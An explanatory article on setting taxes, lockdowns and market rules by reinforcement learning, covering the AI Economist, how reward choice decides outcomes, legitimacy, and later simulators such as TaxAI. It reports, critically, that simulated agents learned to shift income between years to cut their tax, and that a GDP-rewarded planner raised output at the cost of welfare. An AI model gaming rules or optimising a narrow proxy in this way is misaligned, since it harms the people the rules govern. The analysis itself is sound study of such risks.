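# Setting taxes, tariffs and market rules by reinforcement learning: what a reward function leaves out of governance

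## What does it mean to turn a governance decision into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a cumulative numerical score. Its best-known successes are in board games, where the score is obvious because the program either wins or loses. Since 2020 researchers have applied the same method to government. They build a simulated economy, let a learning program set a rule that applies to everyone in it, and score the program on the results. The rule can be a tax schedule, a tariff, an epidemic restriction, an interest rate or the trading rules of a market. It can also be a protocol parameter, which is a number that applies to every user of a blockchain-based financial system, such as the collateral a borrower must post.

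When governments set taxes, tariffs or market rules, parties normally disagree about what the policy is for, ministries bargain, a legislature votes, and the losers campaign to reverse the result. Setting the policy by reinforcement learning requires a formula, chosen before training starts, that scores how good each outcome is as a single number.

### A tax planner, part by part

*The AI Economist* (2020), a preprint, introduced a learning program that sets income tax in a simulated country whose citizens gather materials, trade and build houses. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) explained the design in a longer paper, also called *The AI Economist*. The program is the *agent*, and researchers also call it the *planner* because it sets the public rule for everyone else.

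A program called the *simulator* models the country. At the start of each simulated tax year, the planner receives an *observation* of market prices, the current tax rates and what each citizen owns. It then takes an *action* by choosing a rate between 0 and 100 per cent for each of seven income brackets. The citizens work and trade under those rates, and a formula called the *reward function* turns the resulting state of the country into a score, the *reward*. A learning algorithm then adjusts the planner so that choices followed by high rewards become more likely after similar observations. The cycle repeats millions of times.

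Training produces a *trained policy*, a learned mapping from what the planner observes to what it does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that economists use "policy" for a rule that a government, central bank or regulator sets, while RL researchers use it for the agent's own decision rule. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, avoid the clash by calling the agent's decision rule a "behavioral policy". Here, "trained policy" refers to the agent's decision rule and "public rule" to the tax schedule itself.

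The difference affects what a legislature would be adopting. It could run the training, read off one table of tax rates, debate it and pass it into law as a public rule that a machine suggested. Or it could adopt the trained policy, so that the rates change every year with whatever the planner observes and nobody votes on them again. Zheng and colleagues don't go as far as either option, and describe their results as not ready for real-world use. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) explores the second, bolder option in a thought experiment about a state whose tax rates shift continuously as an RL system learns from the population.

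### What the designer settles before training

Mökander and Schroeder say policymakers would have to decide three things upfront: the goal function (their name for the reward), the variables the system may change, and the data it may use. If the system trains in a simulator, someone must also decide how the simulated people behave.

The designer first chooses a reward, which is rarely the thing people care about. People who want a more equal society may have in mind equal opportunities, equal standing, or an end to hardship. But as Mökander and Schroeder note, it is easier to create good records of how much money people have than of what they do with it or how it affects their well-being, so the designer will probably settle for measuring money. A measurable score that stands in for the real goal is called a *proxy reward*.

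The designer also has to decide how much the future counts. RL systems usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a constant factor for each step of delay. Zheng and colleagues use a factor of 0.998, so over the thousand steps of one of their simulations, a gain at the end counts for about 14 per cent of the same gain at the start. This hardly matters in a toy economy, but it would be one of the main things to argue about in a pension system.

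The designer next chooses which levers the RL system will control. In a full tax system, these include the tax base (what the state taxes at all), the rates, the exemptions and the credits. Mökander and Schroeder warn that an RL system gives no weight to anything outside its goal function and explicit constraints, which they take as a reason to keep the number of levers small. Suppose the reward counts only income inequality and the system controls exemptions. If abolishing a deduction for the costs of disability raises the score a little, nothing in the training weighs against abolishing it unless someone anticipated the case and wrote it into the reward or the constraints.

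The choice of data is only partly technical. The planner in Zheng and colleagues' simulation has each citizen's income from the previous year, but not the citizen's skill, so it can't tell a gifted person who works little from an ordinary one who works hard. That restriction is realistic, because tax authorities don't know people's skill either. Other restrictions just make training easier. Gilbert and colleagues call this "pruning information" and warn that once a system dominates some area of life, public agencies may start to redesign that area around whatever the system measures.

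Designers need simulated people because a tax changes how much people work, and records collected under the old tax don't show what people would do under a new one. The usual solution is *two-level RL*, in which simulated citizens learn to respond to the rule while the planner learns to set it. Each citizen has a reward too. In the AI Economist, it rises with money and falls with labour, and nothing else affects it. These citizens can't emigrate, go on strike or vote. Rawat points out that the ranking of tax schedules in such work depends on people having no responses beyond the ones the designer modelled.

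A state could test policies on real citizens instead of simulated ones, as Mökander and Schroeder's imagined system does. They acknowledge that this would mean treating the population as experimental subjects.

RL researchers usually spend little time on where the reward comes from. Rawat contrasts economists, who put great effort into working out what people's objectives are, with engineers, who typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute the best decisions for it. Taking the objective as given is sensible when the goal is to keep a robot upright, but much less so when setting public rules. Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy".

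### Three tax rules and three rewards

In economics, a *social welfare function* is a formula that ranks whole societies by combining everyone's outcomes into one number. Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, aiming to state precisely the value judgments economists already relied on. A planner's reward function is usually a social welfare function written as code.

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of reward function. Suppose a country of four citizens is choosing between three tax rules, and a simulator has computed each citizen's income once everybody has adjusted to the rule. Rule A gives them 10, 10, 10 and 10. Rule B gives them 9, 12, 18 and 41. Rule C gives them 2, 4, 14 and 80. The more equal rules produce a smaller total income, the familiar trade-off in tax debates.

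To score equality the planner needs a measure of it. The standard one is the *Gini index*, which adds up the income gaps between all pairs of people and scales the result by total income:

Gini = (sum of |income of i − income of j| over every i and j) ÷ (2 × N × total income)

Here N is the number of people, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. The index is 0 when everyone has the same. When one person has everything it reaches (N − 1)/N, which for four people is only 0.75. Zheng and colleagues therefore stretch the scale so that equality runs from 0 to 1:

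Equality = 1 − (N ÷ (N − 1)) × Gini

Under rule B the six gaps are 3, 9, 32, 6, 29 and 23, which add up to 102, or 204 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 80 = 640 gives a Gini index of about 0.319. Four thirds of that is 0.425, so equality is 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. Under rule C the gaps are 2, 12, 78, 10, 76 and 66, which add up to 244, so the Gini index is 488 ÷ 800 = 0.61 and equality is about 0.187. Rule A has no gaps, so its equality is 1.

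| Rule | Incomes | Total income | Gini | Equality | Equality × total | Lowest income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 | **10** |
| B | 9, 12, 18, 41 | 80 | 0.319 | 0.575 | **46** | 9 |
| C | 2, 4, 14, 80 | **100** | 0.61 | 0.187 | 18.7 | 2 |

A planner whose reward is total income chooses C, where the total is 100, compared with 80 in B and 40 in A. If the reward is equality times total income, one of the two objectives in the AI Economist, the planner chooses B, which scores 46, compared with 40 for A and about 18.7 for C. If the reward is the income of the worst-off citizen, the planner chooses A, where that income is 10, compared with 9 in B and 2 in C.

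All three rewards are reasonable. Total income is roughly what people mean by the size of the economy. In 1973, Amartya Sen proposed a measure similar to income multiplied by equality. Concern for the worst-off goes back to the political philosopher John Rawls. But each reward leads to a different rule, and a better learning algorithm can't settle which reward to use. It would only find C more reliably when total income is the reward.

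The choice of rule can also depend on much smaller details of the formula. If total income is multiplied by the square of equality, rule A wins with 40, against about 26.5 for B and 3.5 for C. If equality is left out, which is the same as giving it an exponent of 0, C wins. Exponents of 0, 1 and 2 therefore select C, B and A respectively, and there's no technical reason to prefer any of them. Stretching the Gini scale also affects the scores. *The AI Economist*, in its 2020 version, defined equality as simply 1 minus Gini. On that definition B still wins, with 54.5, but C scores 39 and nearly ties with A, whereas under the later formula C scores less than half as much as A.

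These incomes were chosen to make the point, but something similar happens in the actual research. Zheng and colleagues compared two conventional tax schedules as baselines, one based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez and one modelled on US federal income tax. The Saez schedule always scored higher than the federal one on a sum of citizens' utilities weighted towards the poor, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality multiplied by total income.

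Whoever writes the formula therefore makes the political choice of which rule the country gets, within the limits of the simulator. It is hard to say whether any single number could adequately represent competing values. Even a very good number would leave something out, because all three scores in the table stay the same if the citizens swap places. They don't depend on whether the person with 41 under rule B is the hardest worker in the country or the finance minister's cousin.

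### Legitimacy and contestability

People judge public rules by where they came from as well as by what they do. *Procedural legitimacy* is the standing a decision has because of who made it and how, apart from its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of this idea. On Pettit's view, a state is just if the social order it imposes promotes everyone's freedom from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be one without the other, so a state that imposes a just order in the wrong way is still illegitimate.

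The philosopher Seth Lazar has applied this kind of thinking to computer systems. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he uses the title phrase for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. A tax planner whose output became law would fit this description. In *Lecture I* (2024), on governing what he calls the algorithmic city, Lazar separates how someone exercises power from who exercises it. He calls the first "procedural legitimacy" and the second "proper authority", although the broader usage of "procedural legitimacy" covers both. He argues that both questions become especially demanding when the power is the power to govern.

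Not everyone accepts that procedure matters in itself. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought a law's legitimacy depended on whether it contributed to the happiness of the citizens. If he was right, there is much less to worry about here, since a planner that really did maximise happiness would produce legitimate laws more or less by definition. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this reasoning convinces only the people who stand to gain from the calculation. Under rule C, for example, a citizen who would have had 10 under rule A gets 2, and the only explanation is that the total went up. That citizen might accept the loss after a fair vote, but it's hard to see why the total alone should persuade them.

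*Contestability* is the practical ability of the people a decision affects to learn the reasons for it, dispute them and get the decision changed. Someone who can't find out why her tax bracket pays 45 per cent has little use for a right of appeal, and even a full explanation won't help her much if no official has the power to change the rate. Lazar connects the basic idea of contestability to power in *Lecture I*, reasoning that if rulers must follow procedural standards and the governed can force them to comply, then the governed have some power over the rulers as well.

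Gilbert and colleagues propose that designers of RL systems publish "Reward Reports", which record the rewards, measurements and actions they considered and why they chose the ones they did. The reports are meant partly to let outsiders audit those choices and challenge them in court. In the four-citizen country, the citizen whose income is 2 could at least learn from such a report that the designers had considered using the lowest income as the reward and rejected it.

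Turning a political decision into a formula causes problems, but it also has a benefit. When a parliament passes a budget, nobody writes down how much total income it was willing to give up for how much equality, and its members would probably give different answers if asked. Whoever writes a reward function has to specify that trade-off. Mökander and Schroeder, who are critical of optimising tax in this way, think the most important benefit for democracy is that ends become explicit and formal, so the public can scrutinise and debate them. An opponent of rule B, for example, can argue that the exponent on equality should be 2.

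## How did the AI Economist learn to set taxes, and what did it find?

Researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard University developed the AI Economist. They released preprints in 2020 and 2021, and *Science Advances* published the final version in May 2022. Other researchers still use its simulated economy for testing. For example, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new training method on the four-citizen version.

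### The simulated economy

In the simulator, Gather-Trade-Build, four citizens move around a grid of 25 by 25 squares, or ten around a grid of 40 by 40. They pick up wood and stone, which reappear at random, and can sell them to each other for up to 10 coins a unit. With one unit of each, a citizen can build a house, which pays between 10 and 30 coins depending on the citizen's building skill. This skill never changes and is one of the main sources of inequality.

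Each citizen learns to maximise a utility, which Zheng and colleagues define as

utility = (C^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L

C is the citizen's coins after tax, L is the labour done so far, and η (eta) controls how quickly the utility of an extra coin falls as C grows. In the 2021 version η is 0.23, so an extra coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of someone with 100 coins and about 0.20 to that of someone with 1,000. Moving or gathering adds 0.21 units of labour, a trade adds 0.05 and building a house adds 2.1.

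A simulation runs for ten tax years of 100 steps each. The seven income brackets use the 2018 US federal boundaries, with one coin standing for 1,000 dollars. The planner sets each marginal rate at a multiple of 5 per cent, so it has 21 options per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible schedules. At the end of each year, the simulator collects the tax and divides it all equally among the citizens.

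Suppose a citizen with 1,000 coins can earn 22 more by building another house. Without tax, those coins add about 4.5 to her utility, more than the 2.1 units of labour that building requires, so she builds. At a marginal rate of 80 per cent, she keeps 4.4 coins and pays 17.6 in tax. In a four-citizen country, a quarter of that tax, another 4.4 coins, comes back to her. Her total gain of 8.8 coins adds only about 1.8 to her utility, so she stops building.

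The refund matters only in tiny economies, because in a country of millions nobody gets a noticeable part of their own tax back. With four citizens, a tax rate of 80 per cent discourages work only as much as a rate of 60 per cent would in a large country.

### What the planner's rewards count

At each step, the planner's reward is the change in a social welfare function since the previous step. Discounting aside, the rewards therefore add up to the level of welfare at the end. Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two social welfare functions.

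The first is the score that selected rule B earlier, equality multiplied by total income, which the researchers call productivity. They describe it as a balance between the two goals, but some algebra gives a more exact description. For four citizens ordered from poorest to richest, the product simplifies to

equality × productivity = 2 × C₁ + 4/3 × C₂ + 2/3 × C₃ + 0 × C₄

Rule B's incomes of 9, 12, 18 and 41 give 18 + 16 + 12 + 0 = 46, as before. The richest citizen's coins have zero weight, so if they double and everyone else's stay the same, the score doesn't change. Her work raises the score only through the taxes and purchases that reach other people. This is also true with ten citizens. Someone could defend that as a principle, but it's a strong one that few readers would guess from the phrase "equality times productivity".

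Zheng and colleagues call the second function "utilitarian", a word that usually means adding up everyone's utility with equal weight. They used it that way in 2020, when they listed weighting by inverse income as a separate option. In the 2022 version, the "utilitarian" reward weights each citizen's utility by 1 divided by their income, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the utility of someone with 10 coins counts ten times as much as that of someone with 100. An improvement on this measure doesn't show that the plain sum of utilities went up.

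Oddly, the weighting can also lower the score when one citizen gains and nobody loses. Ignoring labour, the score for two citizens with 10 and 100 coins is about 9.7. If the richer citizen's holding rises to 1,000 coins and the poorer one still has 10, the score falls to about 8.9, because the extra income shrinks the richer citizen's weight faster than it raises her utility.

### Training the planner and the citizens together

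The citizens and the planner each choose their actions with a neural network. All the citizens share one network, but they behave differently because the network receives each citizen's own skill, location and possessions as input. Training one network that interacts with copies of itself makes the learning problem easier, as *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

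Both networks learn during the same simulations, which makes training unstable. When the planner changes the tax rates, it changes what citizens earn from every action, so their old habits may no longer be worthwhile, and as those habits change, the same rates produce a different level of welfare. The problem is worse early in training, because citizens who act almost at random lose utility to labour with every action and rarely finish a house. If taxes are also high and random, the best strategy they can learn is to do nothing.

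Zheng and colleagues dealt with this partly through *curriculum learning*, which starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder. For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the penalty for labour increases gradually. A second phase of a billion steps introduces taxes. In the 2021 settings, the highest rate the planner may choose starts at 10 per cent and rises to 100 per cent over the first 27 million of those steps.

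The other method is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to what a network is trained to maximise. Entropy is the average of −log(probability) over the actions the network takes. For a tax bracket, a planner that picks each of the 21 rates equally often has an entropy of log 21, or about 3, and one that always picks the same rate has an entropy of 0. A large bonus at the start keeps the planner's taxes close to random, so the citizens learn to respond to many different tax schedules. The bonus then shrinks, and at roughly 30 million steps the planner begins to favour particular rates.

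The order matters. When the researchers shrank the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because it was evaluating taxes by the behaviour of citizens who hadn't yet learned to make a living. Even with all the precautions, the planner's reward fluctuated for much of early training.

### Saez's formula and the one-step check

The main alternative to the learned taxes is the formula Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate, τ (tau), at each income level, z, by balancing two effects of raising that rate slightly.

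Suppose the government slightly raises the marginal rate on income around z. Everyone who earns more than z pays more, and the government can share out the money. Let G be the average weight of an extra coin for people above z in the social welfare function, scaled so that the average for the whole population is 1. Moving one coin from those people to the whole population raises social welfare by 1 − G.

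The cost is that people with incomes near z now keep less of what they earn there, so they earn less and the government loses tax. The size of the loss depends on α (alpha), which measures how much income sits near z compared with the number of people above it. It also depends on the *elasticity* e, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra coin rises by 1 per cent. At the best rate the gain equals the loss:

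1 − G = α × e × τ ÷ (1 − τ)

Solving for the rate gives Saez's formula:

τ = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + α × e)

If G is 0.4 and α is 2, for example, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of about 26 per cent, while one of 3 gives about 9 per cent. Much of the formula's appeal is that a government can in principle estimate α and e from tax records without knowing anyone's utility function. But the formula assumes that each person makes a single decision about how much to work, and that one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's income.

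Zheng and colleagues first tried their method in an economy where those assumptions hold. A hundred citizens with different hourly wages each choose once how long to work, and working *h* hours lowers their utility by 0.0005 × *h*^3.5. The exponent sets everyone's elasticity at 0.4. The trained planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as Saez's formula gives, with no statistically significant difference in welfare. Welfare was much lower with no tax or with US federal rates.

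That is good evidence that the training works on problems with a known answer. Nobody knows the answer in Gather-Trade-Build, so the researchers could only check whether the planner beat the alternatives.

### Results in Gather-Trade-Build

It did beat them, by varying amounts. The main map, Open-Quadrant, has four regions with different resources, and citizens can walk between them. These are the gains over the Saez tax that Zheng and colleagues report there:

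| Planner's reward | 4 citizens | 10 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| "Utilitarian" (weighted by inverse income) | more than 8% | more than 2% |
| Equality × productivity | more than 12% | more than 8.6% |

Each figure averages ten training runs. The researchers also tested four ten-citizen versions of a map called Split-World, where water separates the citizens in one half from those in the other. The planner had the highest score in all four, though in one its lead over the federal schedule on equality times productivity wasn't statistically significant.

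The 2020 preprint reported a larger headline gain in equality times productivity, 16 per cent. Zheng and colleagues had given Saez's formula an elasticity estimated from the citizens' past incomes and tax rates, much as a real treasury would have to. For the later versions, they searched for the elasticity that made the formula perform best, which is a tougher test for the AI. They also changed other parts of the experiment, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

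Zheng and colleagues first estimated the elasticity for the Saez formula in the standard way, by training citizens under various flat taxes and measuring how total income changed with the share that people kept. This gave about 0.87. But when they tried different values in the formula, welfare was highest with an elasticity of around 3.

They attribute much of this mismatch to trade. Skilled citizens learn to specialise in building and buy their wood and stone from less skilled citizens, who learn to gather. Only the most skilled citizen in the four-citizen economy earns enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket goes up, she buys fewer materials and prices drop, so the two least skilled citizens lose income even though they never pay that rate. Saez's formula leaves out this effect of one citizen's tax on other citizens' incomes.

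A value of 3 is where the incomplete formula does the least damage in this economy, so it shouldn't be read as the true elasticity. A treasury couldn't test dozens of tax systems on the public to find such a number, so an accurate simulator would be very useful.

The tax schedule learned for four citizens differs from both rival schedules. Its rates are highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under this schedule, the most skilled citizen transfers 46 per cent more to the rest than under the other tax systems, and the less skilled earn 9 per cent more from trading.

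The citizens also learned to pay less tax by concentrating their income in alternate years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 per cent on everything above. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. If she earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, she pays 60. High earners in the simulation learned to do this whenever the rates were lower at the top. They didn't do it under the federal schedule, where rates rise with income and they would have paid more tax. The AI Economist lost more revenue as the practice increased, but it still collected the most overall.

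### What the gains measure

Zheng and colleagues calculated every score from the last 3,000 simulations of training, so the scores measure how well the planner does in the economy it had just trained in for a billion steps, with the same citizens. Beating a general formula under those conditions shows that the optimisation works, but a government can't infer from it how much of the 8 or 12 per cent improvement would remain in an economy that differs from the simulator.

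A comparison with Saez's formula also can't show whether the planner needs to observe the economy. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced the planner's observations in Gather-Trade-Build with a row of ones, so that it could no longer react to prices, incomes or possessions. Its performance stayed the same over three training runs. They conclude that one fixed table of rates is enough in this simulator, though they think real economies may need a system that adjusts.

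Gasztowtt and colleagues also tested the AI Economist's method on three other simulated problems, such as discouraging people from overharvesting apples. In two of the three, it did about as well as or worse than a much simpler technique, which mostly repeats its best choice so far and sometimes tries another. The AI Economist did best on the third, where the planner had to encourage citizens to clean a polluted river.

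This result matters for whether a legislature should adopt a fixed table of tax rates or the trained policy that generates new rates each year. The trained policy is much harder for a legislature to control, and these experiments give no reason to think its yearly adjustments bring any benefit.

In another experiment in the 2020 preprint, Zheng and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the citizens in groups of four. Each game took five minutes, and participants earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, depending on their utility. They played with no tax, under the federal schedule, under the Saez tax and under one learned schedule.

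In the first batch of 51 usable games, the learned schedule roughly matched the Saez tax on equality times productivity and beat having no tax by a statistically significant margin. In the second batch of 60, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on welfare weighted by inverse income. These results are encouraging because the schedule had been learned without human players. But the researchers had to cut the bracket boundaries to a third of their original values because people earned less than the simulated citizens. They also removed trading because they couldn't find a usable enough interface, so the experiment couldn't test whether people's trade responds to taxes as the simulated citizens' trade does. Some players walled others off from wood and stone, which the simulated citizens had not learned to do.

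Even with on-screen help, people often scored lower than the programs, which Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?* takes as a sign that the simulated citizens are "preternaturally rational". Brookings considers the wood-and-stone economy far too simple to produce realistic behaviour. It points out that existing tax models already handle thousands of details of the tax code, but they lack a good account of how people react to large changes. Brookings therefore sees more promise in the learning citizens than in the learning planner.

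Zheng and colleagues defend using rational citizens as a benchmark, arguing that taxes involve high stakes and that people face them repeatedly. They admit that the model omits a lot. All revenue goes back to citizens as cash, so taxes don't fund schools, courts, roads or hospitals, and low taxes can't make those services worse. Citizens can move their income between years but can't hide it. They also can't vote, so a high-scoring tax schedule can't get whoever adopts it voted out. A model without these features can still be useful for studying incentives to work, but it can't support a claim to have found the best tax.

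### Schedules without explanations

When Zheng and colleagues repeated training in the same economy with a different random start, the planner usually ended up with similar tax rates. The median distance between two schedules from the same economy was 0.15, compared with 0.57 for schedules from different economies. The schedules' strange shapes therefore probably depend on details of the economy, including who has access to what, rather than on accidents of training.

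In Split-World, one half of the map has both wood and stone and the other has only stone. A planner rewarded for equality times productivity sets lower tax rates on incomes between 204 and 510 coins than on incomes below 84 when the two most skilled citizens live in the half with both resources. When they live in the stone-only half, it sets higher rates on the higher incomes.

The researchers treat this as evidence that the method adapts well. They also write that it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of the schedules because the environments are complex. An economist can usually defend a tax with a reason that also applies elsewhere, such as that high earners can afford to pay more. The learned schedule can be defended only on the grounds that it scored best in a simulation with these particular people on this map. Someone who objected to the rate on her own bracket would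 have no stated principle to dispute.

Zheng and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest a trade-off between how simple a tax is and how much welfare it produces, but they leave measuring it to future work. If a schedule that people can understand scored only 1 per cent lower, most legislatures would surely prefer it.

### Does the method escape the Lucas critique?

Simulated citizens were necessary because data from an old policy are a poor guide to a new one. The economist Robert Lucas set out the general form of this problem, now called the *Lucas critique*, in 1976. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that people who look ahead notice when a policymaker departs from past habits, revise their expectations and act differently, so responses estimated from old data no longer hold. One recognised exception is a change so modest that the public takes a long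 time to notice it.

Zheng and colleagues say that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the citizens adapt to whatever the planner does. For example, nobody bunches income into alternate years under the federal schedule, so records from that period would not show this income shifting. A treasury that used those records to predict revenue under lower top rates would overestimate it. The simulated citizens learn to shift income on their own, and the planner sets taxes while they are doing so. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a later simulator, addresses the critique in the same way by letting all its economic agents learn.

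However, the citizens relearn only their actions. The designers fix their utility function, cost of labour, skills and available actions. Zheng and colleagues tuned several of these so that incomes under simulated federal taxes would roughly match US incomes in 2018, but many combinations could produce the same match. In one, citizens might care a lot about money and find work tiring, while in another they might care less about money and find work less tiring. Both groups could earn the same under the 2018 rates but respond quite differently to a new tax, and the match to 2018 incomes wouldn't show which group the planner was taxing.

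*Economic World Model* (2026) raises a similar problem about simulated households. A model that fits people's observed decisions may still fail to predict how those decisions change when conditions do, so the paper's method trains the model on both the decisions and how they change. The AI Economist has no data on how real taxpayers' decisions change.

It's also uncertain how well the citizens' responses serve their own goals. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that in economies like these, theory can't guarantee that training reaches an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. There is also no perfect test for an equilibrium, because it would require finding each agent's best response.

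How the planner learns may matter too. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022), co-written by David Parkes, one of the AI Economist's creators, contrasts the AI Economist's joint training with a method that scores each candidate rule only after the affected agents have responded afresh to it. The paper proves that if a rule-setter's updates ignore how its rule shapes the other agents' learning, a standard algorithm can move it, on average, towards worse rules. It's unclear how much this general proof applies to the AI Economist, because its citizens can see the tax rates and have practised reacting to many of them.

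The simulated taxpayers get a billion steps of practice and real ones don't, so the simulation describes at best how people would behave after they had explored a new tax thoroughly. A government also has to deal with how people behave in the first few years.

So the claim holds inside the simulator, where behaviour changes with the tax. For a real country, the critique applies to the simulator's fixed parts, and the AI Economist's experiments don't show whether those parts resemble real people closely enough.

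### The researchers' own warnings

Besides advising against real-world use, Zheng and colleagues warn in their ethics section that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and then hide behind the AI's authority. They also warn that a simulator which represents some communities or kinds of worker badly could recommend biased taxes. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of the paper, but not in the 2022 ethics section, they raise the concern that a government with richer data could set a separate tax for each individual. They expected this to need "robust debate".

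Before publishing, the team sent the paper and its risk assessment to two outside reviewers. They were Simon Chesterman, dean of law at the National University of Singapore, and Lofred Madzou, who worked on AI at the World Economic Forum. Neither raised additional ethical concerns, and both agreed that the research was safe to publish. Their judgement seems right for a model of four people building houses, but it doesn't settle whether a state should set taxes by maximising a score.

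The researchers rely mainly on openness as a safeguard. They released the simulator's code, asked future users to document the ethical issues their models raise, and said that any real policy based on such simulations should rest on code that people can inspect. They hope the approach could democratise policymaking, since anyone could examine and debate the model. Open code would let a critic discover that the richest citizen's coins count for nothing, or rerun the training with a different reward. It would help less in explaining why a particular bracket has a particular rate, which the researchers couldn't explain intuitively either, even with full access to the code.

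## How was the method extended to national economies, epidemics and interest rates?

A simulated economy of four house-builders is too simple to be much use to a finance ministry, so researchers built simulators that resemble real countries. In August 2021, the AI Economist team was the first to do so, with a simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States. Other groups later built tax simulators with thousands of households, used language models as planners and citizens, and trained agents to set interest rates.

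### Lockdowns and federal payments

In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) trained 51 simulated governors, one for each state and one for Washington, D.C. Each governor sets the state's restrictions at one of ten levels of strictness and can change the level at most once every 28 days. The planner, which is the federal government, decides every 90 days how much to pay each person, from nothing to about $55 a day.

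The citizens in this version do not learn. A standard epidemic model moves them from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and tighter restrictions slow the spread. A second model, fitted to data from 2020, predicts unemployment from changes in the restrictions.

Every governor and the planner have a reward of the same form:

reward = α × health index + (1 − α) × economic index

The health index falls with each new death. The economic index depends on output, including federal payments. Before rescaling, it equals 2 − 1/x, where x is output as a share of its level before the pandemic. A fall in output from 100 to 90 per cent therefore lowers the index by 0.11, and a further fall to 80 per cent lowers it by another 0.14. Because the same loss of output lowers the index more when output is already low, federal money reduces the effect of closing businesses on a state's index, which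 gives its governor a reason to close more. The federal government's index subtracts the cost of borrowing the money.

The weight α sets how much output a life is worth, and the researchers inferred it from what governments had done. For each state, they simulated the real restrictions and drew a curve through the result, representing the best attainable combinations of health and output. They then chose the α that would make that result the best point on the curve. If health and output are each measured from 0 to 1, a state that scored 0.6 on both would get an α of about 0.46.

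This method assumes that each governor got the outcome he or she wanted. A governor who closed businesses late because tests were scarce looks the same as one who cared little about deaths, and in both cases the simulated governor gives deaths in that state less weight. The results also undermine the assumption, because if trained governors can achieve better outcomes than the real ones under the same weights, the real outcomes weren't the best attainable. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use should begin by specifying priorities instead of inferring them afterwards.

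The baseline replayed the real restrictions and payments in the simulator from March 2020 to April 2021. The trained governors imposed tighter restrictions early and relaxed them sooner, which produced fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Welfare was 4.7 per cent higher at the federal level and also rose in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions. The trained planner paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality, which helps explain why the states gained less than the federal government.

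When the researchers quadrupled the ratio of health weight to economic weight in the federal government's reward, average federal payments rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion. By contrast, optimisation at the original weights had improved welfare by less than 5 per cent.

The trained governors also had the benefit of hindsight, because the simulator used data from all of 2020, which nobody had in March. Its predictions for early 2021 captured 54 per cent of the variance in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variance in deaths. Trott and colleagues did test the effect of errors in the simulator, which is an advance on the tax experiments. They varied the effect of restrictions on transmission by up to 15 per cent and on unemployment by up to 50 per cent, and the gains survived most combinations. But they could not vary what the simulator left out. In the simulator, infections never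 cross state lines, people never tire of restrictions, and the epidemic affects everyone in a state in the same way.

The trained policies are also easier to understand than the AI Economist's tax schedules. Trott and colleagues replaced the neural network with a simple formula that has a visible weight for each thing a governor observes. The weights show that restrictions tighten as infections rise and loosen as vaccinations rise. They also show that the governors relied heavily on the number of days that had passed, which the researchers think a practitioner might want to remove. Critics can see and object to that reliance, so the obscurity of the earlier schedules was partly a design choice.

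### Taxing thousands of households

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a tax simulator for up to 10,000 households, with starting wealth based on a 2022 survey of American families. The households decide how much to save and how many hours to work. The government controls five numbers: the level and steepness of both an income tax and a wealth tax, and the share of national output it spends.

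TaxAI offers a choice of four rewards for the government:

- the growth rate of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy
- minus the Gini index of income multiplied by the Gini index of wealth
- the sum of all households' utilities, which rise with consumption and fall with hours worked
- a weighted combination of the other three

Under the second reward, an economy with an income Gini of 0.1 and a wealth Gini of 0.9 scores −0.09, which is higher than the −0.16 for an economy where both are 0.4. A planner with this reward could therefore accept an extreme concentration of wealth as long as incomes were nearly equal.

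The researchers compared seven RL methods with a free market and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions so far. With 100 households and total utility as the reward, the best RL method scored about 3,700, compared with 7 for the genetic algorithm and 3 for the free market. These scores show which method did better, but not how many times better, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

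The outcome under the GDP reward is easier to interpret. Mi and colleagues looked closely at one method and found that the richest tenth of households had an average yearly utility of 8.7, while the poorest half had −25.6. The richest tenth consumed about 190 times as much per household. They recognise that this method, which was rewarded for GDP, reached a high GDP by compromising social welfare.

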